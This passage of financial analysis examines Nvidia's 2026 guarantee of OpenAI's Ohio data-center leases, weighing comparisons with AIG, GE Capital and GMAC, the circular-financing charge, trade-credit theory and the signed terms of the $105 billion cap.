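Hoffman's comparison with AIG is the most alarming in the July coverage. AIG was a large insurer, and much of its trouble came from a small unit, AIG Financial Products. Until about the start of 2006, the unit sold banks credit default swaps, promising to cover losses on the safest layers of bundled mortgages and other loans. It charged low fees because hardly anyone expected those layers to lose money.

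Many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the bundles lost market value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. When house prices fell, banks demanded billions of dollars, long before most of the expected losses had occurred. AIG had also lent out bonds in return for cash and put much of that cash into mortgage investments. The borrowers now wanted their money back, which added to AIG's shortage of cash. On 15 September 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which led to more demands for collateral. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

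Hoffman wrote that risky mortgages went into AIG "and came out stamped AAA", but the layers of debt that AIG insured usually had AAA ratings already, and its promise mainly let banks set aside less money against losses. Nvidia's promise may do more to change how lenders see the debt, because OpenAI has no investment-grade rating. In both cases, the guarantor takes in little money at the start and may owe a great deal later, and many lenders come to depend on one company's strength. A high rating offers limited comfort, since S&P rated AIG at AA, the rating Nvidia had in July, until May 2008, four months before the rescue.

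According to The State of AI, Nvidia accounts for its earlier lease guarantees as credit derivatives, the class of contract that includes credit default swaps. Companies have to report changes in the estimated value of derivatives as gains or losses. If Nvidia treated the Ohio guarantee the same way, it might report a loss years before paying anything.

A reported loss does not use up cash, though, and AIG needed rescuing because it was running out of cash. Here the comparison is much weaker:

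- **Number of contracts.** AIG had insured many bundles for many banks, and a fall in house prices hurt most of them at once. Nvidia was discussing one campus with one tenant. Nothing would offset the loss if OpenAI failed, but investors can examine a single project far more easily than thousands of mortgages.
- **Collateral.** The July reports did not mention collateral, but they left out most other terms too, so nobody could rule it out. In August Nvidia guaranteed the value of the data centers, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. A shortfall in a building's value takes time to establish, whereas AIG had to find cash within days of a fall in market prices.
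- **Short-term borrowing.** In June Nvidia had $81 billion of cash and securities and only $8.5 billion of debt, according to S&P figures in Asianet Newsable. The $25 billion of bonds it sold that month added to both. Lenders could not drain Nvidia's cash by refusing to renew short-term loans, as AIG's counterparties did by asking for their money back.

A mismatch between long commitments and short-term money may still exist elsewhere in the deal. In July, the short-seller Jim Chanos compared AI investment to the institutions that funded long-term positions with short-term loans before 2008. According to 张's Wallstreetcn article *上游订单爆表、下游不计代价！“大空头”查诺斯*, he complained that companies were making 20-year decisions based on today's short-term prices for computing. Chanos was speaking about the whole industry, before the Ohio story appeared, but OpenAI's proposed lease fits his description well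 because it would run for up to 20 years while many of OpenAI's customers pay by the month.

Hoffman also saw "echoes" of General Electric and General Motors, which she wrote "were nearly toppled by their finance arms in 2008". GE Capital had grown from financing GE's products into a huge lender on property, credit cards and much else, and brought in about half of GE's profit. It relied heavily on commercial paper, debt that companies repay within months and usually replace with new debt. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, investors became reluctant to buy commercial paper. GE raised $15 billion by selling shares, $3 billion of them to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, and GE Capital began issuing debt with a US government guarantee.

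General Motors fits Hoffman's description less well. It went bankrupt in June 2009, mainly because car sales collapsed and its costs were high, and it had already sold 51% of its finance arm, GMAC, in 2006. GMAC still made things worse. It had lost heavily on mortgages and was struggling to borrow, so in October 2008 it stopped lending to car buyers with credit scores below 700. Many would-be GM buyers could no longer get a loan from the company's usual lender.

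GMAC is probably the most useful of the three comparisons, because it shows what can happen to a manufacturer's sales when customers depend on financing that suddenly disappears. If Nvidia became unwilling or unable to give more guarantees, customers who needed them would buy fewer chips, even if they wanted as many as before. Nvidia's guarantees carry less of the funding risk that brought down GMAC, because GMAC and GE Capital lent borrowed money, while a guarantor has no loans of its own to refinance. But the two lenders' biggest losses came largely from property and mortgages, which had little to do with cars or jet engines. Nvidia would be guaranteeing customers in its own industry, so its guarantees would be most likely to cost it money when its sales were already falling.

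Hoffman herself pointed out that AIG didn't need to be involved in mortgages, whereas Nvidia has to help build AI data centers. She left open whether Nvidia can bear the risk.

### Four different accusations

"Circular" can mean several things, the most serious of which is fake revenue, a form of fraud. A company fakes revenue when it records sales that have no substance, for example when it gives a customer money that comes back without anyone receiving a useful product. None of the critics above accused Nvidia of this. Burry's "around and around" comes closest, but he was describing purchases of real chips. The July facts could not have supported the accusation, because the first phase of the campus was not due until 2028 and Nvidia had not yet sold anything for it.

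A company reports revenue early when it records real sales too soon or uses generous credit to bring them forward. Lucent, the telephone-equipment maker, is the usual example from the dot-com era. The Next Web raised this issue about Nvidia's offers to let AI startups use computing now and pay later, but not about the Ohio lease. Chanos made a related complaint, that customers were leaving chips in warehouses and delaying when they record depreciation on them. That would inflate the customers' profits more than Nvidia's revenue.

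In Ohio, this problem could arise from the financing of up to $350 billion of chips, which is under separate discussion. Nvidia could record a sale when it delivered the chips and then wait years for the money. US accounting rules allow that only if the seller will probably be paid, so investors would need to ask how Nvidia had judged OpenAI's ability to pay. The guarantee of the lease and construction debt doesn't raise this question because it produces no chip sales by itself.

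Axios and Hoffman worried mostly about concentrated risk, the accusation that the July facts support best. If the reported terms were right, Nvidia was considering a guarantee many times larger than all its existing lease guarantees combined, for a customer in which it already held a large stake. Critics could accept that every sale was real and properly recorded and still think that Nvidia was risking too much on one company.

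Some critics complain that poor disclosure limits what investors can see. The Next Web cites an estimate that big technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments for AI came to around $1.65 trillion. These are binding promises that companies disclose but do not record as debt. In February, Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) raised the problem for the largest cloud companies. In August, Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to assess companies' total potential leverage, according to Semafor. Both were describing these cloud companies, but *AI Credit*, from the rating agency KBRA, includes Nvidia among seven companies whose off-balance-sheet commitments have become an important consideration for lenders. KBRA also advises against simply adding all these commitments together and recommends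 analyzing contingent support, such as guarantees, separately from fixed obligations that work like debt.

In July, Nvidia had not yet signed the Ohio guarantee. For its earlier guarantees, it had disclosed the most it could owe and the amount in escrow, and had described their fair value as immaterial, according to The State of AI. Investors could therefore see the maximum loss but not how Nvidia had estimated the chance of having to pay. That mattered little when the maximum was $3.5 billion. When Nvidia signed the Ohio contract on 17 August, it disclosed a $105 billion cap in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Hong. With a cap that large, Nvidia's assumptions about OpenAI became far more important to anyone valuing the company.

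## The case that the guarantee is sound business

On 17 August, the day Nvidia signed the guarantee, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, defended it in Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. He argues that Nvidia is reserving scarce supply, as it already does with memory chips, and that the Ohio site will stay valuable even if OpenAI leaves. Huang bases his case mainly on the site, whereas critics in July had mostly asked whether OpenAI could pay.

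### Reserving land and power

Huang starts by conceding to the critics that frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". A young company may lack long contracts and a record of repaying debts, even if its sales are rising fast. Billy Leung saw OpenAI's need for a guarantor as a sign of "funding strain", but Huang treats it as a problem that OpenAI will outgrow as it matures.

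He next argues that land, power and shell (a data center's site, electricity supply and buildings, without the computers) have become hard to find. Rooprai and Bautzer attribute the shortage to an aging, strained power grid and to communities that fear higher electricity bills and wasted water. The Ohio project has fewer of these problems because it will build its own power plants and has the state's support. But land and power may not be the worst shortage. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Huang to rank the industry's constraints during NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) on 26 August, he replied that the "entire supply chain is challenged".

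Huang then compares the guarantee to Nvidia's orders for memory and other components, which it places years ahead because it can see what its customers plan to buy. The two are similar in that Nvidia makes a fixed promise based on a forecast and loses money if the forecast is too high. But Nvidia can put memory chips into computers for any customer, and Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, says most of its supply commitments fall within three years. The Ohio guarantee supports one tenant in one place for up to 20 years. A slump in AI could also leave Nvidia with too much memory and an empty campus at the same time.

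### "No. OpenAI will pay the lease"

Huang's reply to the charge of circular financing begins with these words and then repeats his comparison with supply-chain management. The first part is accurate about the cash. If OpenAI pays its rent for 20 years, Nvidia will never pay anything under the guarantee. (Some of OpenAI's money did come from Nvidia, which invested $30 billion in the company in February.)

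State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) objects that the question was "whose credit makes the lease financeable at all", since nobody was confused about who would pay the rent. The answer is Nvidia's. Under the August contract, the guarantee ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory rating of its own, which strongly supports both this answer and Hoffman's July remark that Nvidia was lending its rating.

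The Ohio deal is circular, and Huang's "No" is wrong, because circular financing can involve credit as well as cash. But a circular deal can still be good business, as a carmaker's loans to car buyers are if enough buyers repay.

Kress gave a better answer on the earnings call, where she acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing" and defended the support by its expected returns: the labs' demand, the sales they would bring Nvidia, and gains on the nearly $50 billion it had invested in them. She said Nvidia's risk was limited because other customers could use the computing capacity, and that labs needing help from Nvidia's balance sheet would account for about a quarter of its business the following year. That figure is consistent with Huang's post, which describes customers who secure their own sites as most of Nvidia's business, but a quarter is still a large share to come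 from buyers who need Nvidia's credit.

### From software to a new tenant

Huang's reason for thinking that another customer could replace OpenAI begins with CUDA, the software platform that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. His argument has five links:

1. **Compatibility.** Developers everywhere write for CUDA, so a program that runs on one Nvidia system will generally run on another. Nvidia's engineers can also keep improving systems that customers have already installed.
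2. **Versatility.** The same machines can prepare data, train a model, refine it and then run it for users. Many competing chips only do the last of these jobs.
3. **Fungibility.** Because so many customers can use the machines for so many purposes, one customer can take over another's capacity without much modification.
4. **Utilization and durability.** Machines that can change hands easily spend less time idle and earn money for more years.
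5. **Financing.** Lenders can expect rent from somebody even if the first customer leaves, so they are willing to lend against the equipment.

The first three links are claims about technology, and they are fairly convincing. NVIDIA says its hardware runs models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as well as the leading open models, so a new tenant would probably not have to rewrite much software. The last two links also require enough demand for computing, which compatibility does not create. The guarantee would matter most after OpenAI had failed, when other AI companies might be cutting back too.

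Huang has some evidence that Nvidia's hardware lasts. In a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026) in May, he said that GPUs Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier were "rising in price faster than good wine". This counts against the common assumption that AI chips are nearly worthless after a few years. But prices of old equipment rise when buyers can't get enough of the new. Kress expects Nvidia's supply to fall short of demand at least until the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. The first Ohio buildings open later that year, so the period covered by Nvidia's shortage forecast ends before the guarantee begins.

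CUDA makes Nvidia's computers easier to rent out, but the guarantee covers the land, power and building shell. A new tenant would value the Ohio buildings mainly for their electricity, which could run any company's chips. CUDA helps indirectly, because Nvidia is to be the site's exclusive supplier of computing and most potential tenants already use its hardware. A tenant such as Google, which has its own chips, might want the site only if Nvidia gave up that exclusivity.

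Huang's claims about the site and the chips also conflict. He expects OpenAI to replace the hardware in Ohio several times, and Kress said that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the one before. If power is the scarce resource, a difference that large is a good reason to replace old machines early. That makes the site more valuable, which helps Nvidia's case for this guarantee because it covers the site, but it also makes the chips worse security for a loan.

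### The sales Nvidia expects

Huang estimates that the site's first 4.25 IT-gigawatts would hold about 1.5 million GPUs per generation of hardware, with each generation bringing Nvidia $150–200 billion in revenue. IT-gigawatts measure the power available to the computers themselves after cooling and other overhead. He puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments across all its sites at about 12 gigawatts, which could grow to about 16, and says that "at these levels" Nvidia could sell OpenAI roughly $600 billion of computing through 2030.

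The earnings call makes it possible to check these figures, because Nvidia disclosed how much it earns per gigawatt from each generation. Multiplying by the sizes Huang gives produces the following totals:

| Hardware generation | Revenue per gigawatt | Ohio, first 4.25 gigawatts | OpenAI, 12 gigawatts | OpenAI, 16 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $18 billion | $77 billion | $216 billion | $288 billion |
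| Blackwell | $25 billion | $106 billion | $300 billion | $400 billion |
| Vera Rubin | $40 billion | $170 billion | $480 billion | $640 billion |

The Ohio estimate therefore assumes that Nvidia will earn about as much per gigawatt as it expects from Vera Rubin, and more than twice what it earned from Hopper. This may be cautious, because Huang told analysts that revenue per gigawatt would keep rising after Vera Rubin. Rising revenue per gigawatt also means that OpenAI pays more for hardware with each generation, even if its electricity supply stays the same.

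State of AI's summary of the case for the deal compares $105 billion of risk with $600 billion of sales, which is too generous to Nvidia for two reasons. First, the $600 billion fits 16 gigawatts much better than 12, and Rooprai and Bautzer also read it that way. To reach 16, Nvidia would have to use its option to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts in Ohio, which would add about $93 billion to the $105 billion cap if that support cost as much per gigawatt as the first phase. Second, almost eight of the 12 gigawatts are at other sites, which this guarantee doesn't cover.

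Both estimates assume that OpenAI can pay for the chips. The first generation in Ohio alone would cost more than the $122 billion OpenAI raised in its last funding round, and the guarantee helps with that bill only by making the building cheaper to rent. OpenAI would then need a similar sum for every upgrade. Huang says the site can support "multiple upgrade cycles" over 20 years. If OpenAI replaced everything every five years, it would buy four generations for $600–800 billion. But nobody knows what AI hardware will cost in the 2040s or whether Nvidia will still make the best of it, so the later generations deserve much less weight than the first.

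### Morningstar and Danni Hewson

The investment research company Morningstar had defended the July proposal before Huang published his post. In a note on the reported $250 billion guarantee, it kept its estimate of Nvidia's value at $280 a share, about 42% above the closing price on 27 July. It wrote that investors should be aware of such deals, but that the report was not a sign that AI demand was "a mirage", because use of AI was growing exponentially and companies that rent out AI computing power seemed to have too little of it.

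Morningstar did not estimate how much the guarantee might cost. By leaving its estimate of the shares' value unchanged, it implied that any expected loss was either small or offset by extra sales, but it didn't say which. It also rated the uncertainty of that estimate "very high".

Morningstar saw the Ohio proposal as a larger version of what Nvidia already did for neoclouds such as Sharon AI and Firmus. Nvidia promises those companies a minimum revenue in exchange for a share of what they earn above it. Kress described this as getting "paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. The Ohio terms appear less favorable to Nvidia. State of AI found nothing in Nvidia's August filing about what it would receive for the guarantee, so Nvidia's return may come entirely from selling hardware.

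After Nvidia signed the smaller guarantee, Danni Hewson, head of financial analysis at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Reuters that investors were "right to be worried" about the loop of AI deals, but that in a field with so few companies "there was always going to be a degree of circular financing". She said the real test would be whether the investments earned decent returns, which would take time to find out.

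Hewson is right that some circularity is inevitable in a small field. Only a few companies need millions of GPUs, and most of them buy from Nvidia, so almost any investment Nvidia makes in AI will be in a customer or a customer's supplier. That explains why the same names keep appearing in these deals, but it isn't a reason for Nvidia to guarantee anyone's rent. The small field also makes the guarantee riskier, because fewer companies could take over a campus this large.

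### Why suppliers finance their customers

Economists have for decades studied trade credit, a simpler kind of vendor financing in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the buyer pay later, often after 30 days. Why suppliers offer it at all is a puzzle, since banks specialize in judging borrowers.

Petersen and Rajan (1997), in *Trade Credit*, found evidence that small firms use more trade credit when banks and other financial institutions won't lend to them. They give three reasons why a supplier might lend when a bank refuses. The supplier can learn about the buyer more easily, for instance by noticing when orders shrink. If it has to take the goods back, it can get more for them than a bank could, since it already knows who else wants them. It also has an "implicit equity stake" in the buyer, because it earns a margin on future sales if the buyer survives, and so gains from the buyer's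 growth somewhat as a shareholder would.

*In-Kind Finance* (Burkart and Ellingsen, 2004) offers a different explanation: goods are harder to misuse than cash. In their model, a business owner can either invest what the firm borrows or divert it for private benefit. Diverted cash is worth more to the owner where the law protects lenders badly. Diverted goods are worth only a fraction of what diverted cash is worth, and that fraction is lowest for goods that are hard to resell. If diverted cash is worth 50 cents on the dollar to the owner and diverted goods are worth a fifth of that, diverting $100 in cash gains the owner $50, but diverting $100 of goods gains only $10. A supplier can therefore trust the owner with goods when a bank would not lend the same amount in cash.

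The model also implies that trade credit can make banks lend more. Goods bought on credit add more to what the owner can earn by running the business properly than to the reward for cheating. The owner then has less reason to cheat, so the bank raises the owner's credit limit.

In Ohio, too, a supplier's support makes lenders more willing to lend, but for a different reason. SB Energy's lenders can rely on Nvidia to cover part of the loss if OpenAI fails. The guarantee may lower OpenAI's rent, but otherwise it does little to make OpenAI more likely to pay.

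Fungibility, which is central to Huang's argument, is a disadvantage in this model because goods that anyone can use are easier to divert. Burkart and Ellingsen study what a borrower can do with an asset, and they note that other economists have studied what creditors can do with it after a default. The best security would be hard for the borrower to misuse and easy for the creditor to reuse. A leased data center meets the first condition, since OpenAI would struggle to sell SB Energy's buildings in secret. Huang uses his five links to argue that it also meets the second.

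### Where the guarantee fits the theory

Nvidia is probably a better judge than most banks of how much computing OpenAI will need in 2029, because it is an investor in OpenAI, sees the company's chip orders years ahead, and knows how heavily other customers use its hardware. Nvidia has no obvious advantage in judging whether OpenAI can pay rent in 2045, and it has a reason to be optimistic because it wants the sale.

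The theory applies less well to resale here, because Nvidia's resale expertise is in chips, which the guarantee does not cover. Nvidia could not move buildings in Pike County to a customer in Texas. Its contacts would help it find a tenant willing to come to Ohio, but the rent would depend on the local power supply and on how many other data centers were empty.

The guarantee differs most from trade credit in its length. In Burkart and Ellingsen's model, trade credit is short because the supplier loses its advantage once the buyer has turned the goods into something easy to sell. A supplier on 30-day terms can also stop deliveries when a customer falls behind, and lose only a month or so of sales. Nvidia could refuse to sell OpenAI new hardware, which is a serious threat, but it would still owe whatever it had guaranteed. Trade credit can also be very expensive for the buyer. A common invoice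 offers a 2% discount for paying within 10 days instead of 30, and a buyer who waits the full 30 days is in effect borrowing at 44.6% a year.

The strongest argument for the guarantee is Nvidia's margin on extra sales. Kress expects a gross margin of 72–73% in fiscal 2028. A supplier with margins that high can take risks that a bank can't, since a bank earns only interest. The guarantee also works like a discount for OpenAI alone, so Nvidia can help a customer with weak credit without cutting the price for Microsoft or Amazon, which don't need the help.

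High margins protect Nvidia less on the guarantee, though, than they would if it sold chips on credit. If a customer fails to pay for $100 of chips that cost $28 to make, Nvidia has spent only $28, whereas it loses the full $100 if it has to pay that amount under the guarantee.

The value of the deal to Nvidia therefore depends heavily on how many of the sales it would have made anyway. The low end of Huang's estimate for one generation is $150 billion, which at a 72% margin would produce $108 billion of gross profit, slightly more than the $105 billion cap. If Nvidia would have made three-quarters of those sales without the guarantee, to OpenAI at other sites or to other customers, the guarantee would have earned it $27 billion, about what it would expect to lose from a one-in-four chance of paying the whole cap. If it would have made nine-tenths of them, the guarantee would have earned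 about $11 billion, roughly the expected loss from a one-in-ten chance of paying in full. Later generations would add to these profits.

For now, OpenAI's purchases probably add little to Nvidia's total sales, because Nvidia says it can sell more chips than it can produce, and any that OpenAI didn't buy would go to someone else. The guarantee makes more sense if Nvidia expects to have plenty of chips by about 2028 but too few powered buildings to put them in, as Huang's argument about land and power implies.

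The guarantee also protects Nvidia from competitors. According to Burke, the deal closes the largest campus in OpenAI's plans to AMD and Broadcom. OpenAI is developing its own chip, Jalapeño, and on the earnings call an analyst asked Huang why Nvidia was supporting labs that wanted to replace its products. Huang answered that such chips mostly do one job for one company, whereas Nvidia's work everywhere, and that he had "100% confidence" in the labs remaining customers. If he is right, Nvidia gave up something valuable for exclusivity it hardly needed. The exclusivity is worth a great deal to Nvidia if he is wrong, but OpenAI may then have to fill its largest campus with hardware that costs more than its competitors', making it harder to pay the rent.

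## What Nvidia signed in August 2026

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In July, the Wall Street Journal described a guarantee that would have covered the entire 10-gigawatt campus, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. On Friday 14 August, the Journal reported a smaller guarantee, worth less than $120 billion and limited to the first phase. Nvidia signed the following Monday, with a cap of $105 billion.

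The cap is 58% below the July figure, but it also covers much less of the site. The site's 10 gigawatts of electricity generation will supply 8 IT-gigawatts of computing, according to Nvidia's 17 August announcement (Nvidia, 2026). The $105 billion cap applies to the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | IT-gigawatts covered | Amount per IT-gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July (reported) | about $250 billion | 8 | $31.3 billion |
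| 14 August (reported) | under $120 billion | 4.25 | under $28.2 billion |
| 17 August (signed) | up to $105 billion | 4.25 | $24.7 billion |

The guarantee shrank by about 21% per IT-gigawatt. At the July rate, 4.25 IT-gigawatts would have needed a guarantee of about $133 billion. So roughly $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction came from covering less of the site, and only $28 billion from guaranteeing less per IT-gigawatt. Dividing July's $250 billion by 10 gigawatts gives $25 billion per gigawatt, which hides the drop because the 10 gigawatts refer to power generation, not computing.

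Nvidia could still reverse most of the reduction by using its option to support the rest of the campus, which would bring the total to about $198 billion at the August rate. But the choice is Nvidia's alone, so OpenAI and SB Energy cannot count on it.

Nvidia has not said why the guarantee changed. The best available explanation is a Journal report, cited by State of AI, that the guarantee became smaller after investors raised concerns about how much risk Nvidia was taking on. There may also have been little need to guarantee the later phases in 2026, because everything beyond the first 800 megawatts still requires new power plants, transmission lines and permits.

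State of AI argues that the $250 billion figure made the final figure look modest. Nvidia's shares were near a record high on the day it signed. Its first lease guarantee, less than a year earlier, was for only $860 million.

### The chips and the $500 billion financing platforms

In July Nvidia was also discussing how to finance up to $350 billion of chips for the site. Neither company has announced an outcome. The August guarantee covers land, power and the building shell, and Nvidia did not mention financing for the chips in its announcement.

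The guarantee agreement lets Nvidia enter the buildings to inspect, repossess or sell any equipment it owns there. Nvidia would need this right if it financed OpenAI's chips by leasing them instead of selling them. But the clause could be a precaution, so it is weak evidence of a leasing deal.

On 10 August, a week before signing the guarantee, Nvidia announced that it had signed memoranda with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR on another way of paying for AI hardware, through what Nvidia calls "independent compute financing platforms". The aim is to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. This is separate from the plan with SK Group in Korea, which Nvidia also valued at more than $500 billion. None of the money was committed at that point because the partnerships still depended on final agreements, as Brookfield also noted.

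The Ohio campus will use DSX, Nvidia's standard design for AI data centers. Burke writes that the platforms had presented DSX designs as a basis for underwriting, the process by which lenders judge a loan. A standard design could make underwriting easier because lenders would not have to evaluate a different kind of data center each time.

Two banks interpreted the August announcement differently, according to State of AI, which cites CNBC. Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw a move away from vendor financing, with the burden falling on the financial firms instead of Nvidia's balance sheet. Traders at Wells Fargo thought Nvidia would remain part of the financing. Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% that day.

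The Ohio guarantee a week later supports Wells Fargo's reading of Nvidia's overall strategy. It does not settle who will bear the risk on the platforms' loans, because the guarantee covers the site and those loans would finance hardware. The final agreements will have to show whether the outside investors lend without any promise from Nvidia, which would mean Arya was right about the platforms, or ask for guarantees, which would return much of the risk to Nvidia.

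The deal made another analyst's assessment outdated even faster. On 11 August, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley told clients that Nvidia's direct credit exposure was "mostly confined" to guarantees for a couple of smaller neoclouds. That fairly described what Nvidia had disclosed, but six days later its maximum exposure under all its guarantees had risen from $3.5 billion to $108.5 billion.

### The agreements and when they take effect

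Nvidia disclosed the main terms on 17 August in an 8-K, which US companies use to report important events between regular filings. On 26 August, Nvidia (2026) attached the standard form of the guarantee to its 10-Q, the report for the quarter to 26 July. Many details are missing from the form, including the exact payment formula. Nvidia also withheld the schedule of guaranteed minimum values and the credit rating that would end the guarantee. In *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), which quotes the 8-K at length, Universal Asset Owners had expected the form to include both.

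Nvidia signed several guarantees, one for each lease they cover. OpenAI signed 17 leases for about 8 gigawatts, according to 李's *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, a Wallstreetcn account of the Journal's reporting on SB Energy's draft prospectus. The guarantees cover nine construction phases. If the 17 leases are equal in size, nine of them would total 4.24 gigawatts, almost exactly the capacity Nvidia is supporting, so each phase probably has its own lease. The cap would then average about $11.7 billion per lease.

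The form is also the clearest evidence so far that OpenAI could not have got these leases alone. The landlord, an SB Energy affiliate, agreed to each lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided its guarantee. According to 李, SB Energy told investors in its draft prospectus that its ability to finance the Ohio project depended largely on Nvidia's support. The July critics were right that the deal rested on Nvidia's credit.

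Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, which requires a finished data center. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which runs from early 2028 to early 2029, and the rest by 2030. Until then, its exposure is much smaller than the cap. It rises as buildings open, then declines over the 20-year leases. The July talks also covered SB Energy's construction debt, but the signed guarantees do not, so SB Energy and its lenders bear most of the risk that the buildings are late or never finished.

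They may not bear all of it. The form defines a payment that applies if a lease ends before a building is ready for service, but Nvidia redacted how to calculate it. Nvidia does not owe the main shortfall payment until the building meets the conditions for service, even if OpenAI has already failed. If the landlord decides finishing the building makes no commercial sense, the two sides can agree to abandon it, and the guarantee ends.

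### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

OpenAI can trigger the guarantee by becoming insolvent and so defaulting on a lease, or by failing to pay what it owes under one. A missed payment counts only after the landlord has notified Nvidia and allowed time for the payment to be made. Nvidia may make the payment itself to keep the lease in force. For the guarantee to be triggered, the landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so.

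Nvidia then gets a period to check that the conditions have been met, during which it covers certain costs. Before the period ends, it can choose from five remedies:

1. **Take over the lease.** Nvidia, or another company it chooses, becomes the tenant. It owes no shortfall payment but takes on the obligations of the lease.
2. **Find another tenant.** The landlord must make commercially reasonable efforts to let the building again.
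3. **Sell the property.** The landlord puts it on the market.
4. **Let the lease end.** Nvidia allows the landlord to terminate it.
5. **Wait.** Nvidia can put off the decision for up to a year if it keeps paying certain costs, and then choose one of the other four.

According to The Next Web, SB Energy must first try to re-let the site at the same price, then try to sell it, and only then claim the shortfall. The published form presents re-letting and sale as alternatives, and Nvidia generally chooses between them. But the form's detailed rules for each remedy are redacted and could require an attempted sale after re-letting fails.

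The ability to choose could be worth a lot to Nvidia. In a brief downturn, it could wait or take over the lease instead of selling a campus when buyers are scarce. If demand for computing remained strong and only OpenAI was in trouble, Nvidia could bring in one of its other customers. But taking over the lease might make Nvidia responsible for many years of rent, so it would have to be fairly confident of finding someone to use the building.

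The landlord must also try to collect from any insurance for lost rent and from a separate guarantee by the tenant's parent. The parent is presumably OpenAI itself, because an OpenAI affiliate signs each lease. Money collected this way reduces Nvidia's maximum liability, and any that arrives after Nvidia has paid goes to Nvidia. For certain running costs, the landlord must use OpenAI's security deposit and any reserve for debt payments before asking Nvidia to pay.

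### How the shortfall payment works

Each lease has a guaranteed minimum value. If a trigger occurs and Nvidia does not take over the lease, it generally owes the difference between that value and whatever the landlord recovers from a new lease or a sale:

Nvidia's payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered

If the result is negative, Nvidia pays nothing. Suppose, using an invented figure, that OpenAI defaults on a lease with a guaranteed minimum value of $25 billion:

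| Landlord recovers | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|
| $25 billion, by re-letting in full | nothing |
| $20 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 billion | $15 billion |

This leaves out the costs Nvidia covers while it checks the claim or waits. The invented lease is also about twice as large as the average suggested by the $105 billion cap.

A default later in the lease should cost Nvidia less, because the guaranteed amount is expected to fall over time. If it had dropped to $15 billion by the tenth year, recovering $10 billion would leave Nvidia owing $5 billion instead of $15 billion. But the property may also be worth less by then. Nvidia's risk depends on whether the guaranteed amount falls faster than the price a buyer or new tenant would pay, which nobody outside the deal can determine without the missing schedule.

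The amount Nvidia owes could also depend on how the contract values a new tenant's rent. The form includes a redacted discount rate, the percentage used to convert future payments into today's value. If a replacement tenant agreed to pay $2 billion a year for 20 years, the rent would total $40 billion, but at a discount rate of 8% it would be worth about $19.6 billion today. If the formula counts rent this way, Nvidia would still owe about $5.4 billion on the hypothetical $25 billion lease, even with the building occupied.

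The $105 billion cap applies to what Nvidia pays after subtracting recoveries, which answers a question State of AI raised on the day of the 8-K. Nvidia would therefore approach the cap only if OpenAI defaulted on nearly everything soon after the buildings opened and the landlord recovered almost nothing. Each guarantee also has its own limit, with exceptions for some costs that Nvidia redacted, but the $105 billion cap covers all the guarantees together.

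### Rent or buildings, ten years or twenty

News outlets disagreed about what Nvidia had guaranteed. State of AI's headline called it OpenAI's rent, while The Next Web wrote that Nvidia was backing the buildings, not the rent. Both descriptions are partly right. The 10-Q limits the guarantees to "defined portions of lease and power payments", and Huang's August post adds "a specified residual-value commitment". The shortfall payment concerns the value of the property, but Nvidia must also pay some lease and power costs while it decides what to do. The guaranteed minimum value includes power and transmission costs as well as the data center.

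A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset or lease will be worth at least a set amount. Nvidia pays under its guarantee only if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent within 20 years. If OpenAI pays its rent for that long, the guarantee expires and Nvidia owes nothing, even if the buildings are worthless. The Next Web compares the guarantee to a car lease, where someone guarantees what the car will be worth when the customer returns it. That comparison is misleading about when Nvidia pays. In that respect, the guarantee is closer to a credit default swap on OpenAI, with the property's remaining value deducted from the payout.

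The guarantee also covers much less than the full rent. SB Energy has a $430 billion backlog of data-center contracts, according to SiliconANGLE, and 李 puts the capacity under contract at nearly 9 gigawatts. That is about $48 billion per gigawatt, or around $200 billion for the 4.25 gigawatts Nvidia supports. By this rough estimate, the cap is about half of what OpenAI has agreed to pay for those phases.

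The lease runs for 20 years, according to both Nvidia's 10-Q and *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised the landlord. SentiSense's *Nvidia Pledges Over $100B to Back OpenAI's Massive Ohio AI Data Center* refers to both a 20-year and a 10-year lease, but the 10-year figure is incorrect.

### OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia

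OpenAI must repay Nvidia for "any and all amounts actually paid" under the guarantees, according to the 8-K that Universal Asset Owners quotes. But State of AI points out that Nvidia pays only when OpenAI is insolvent or has failed to pay its rent, and a company in that position is unlikely to have billions of dollars to repay Nvidia.

When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors usually share whatever is left, but secured lenders have first claim on the assets pledged to them. If Nvidia had paid $15 billion on the hypothetical lease and creditors like it received 10 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would recover $1.5 billion.

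Nvidia's position could be worse than theirs, because the agreement puts its claim on OpenAI behind the landlord's. A guarantor that pays someone's debt can normally take over the creditor's rights against the debtor, but Nvidia gave up that right. If it receives money from OpenAI on such a claim before it has paid the landlord the full shortfall, it must hand that money to the landlord, which counts it toward what Nvidia owes.

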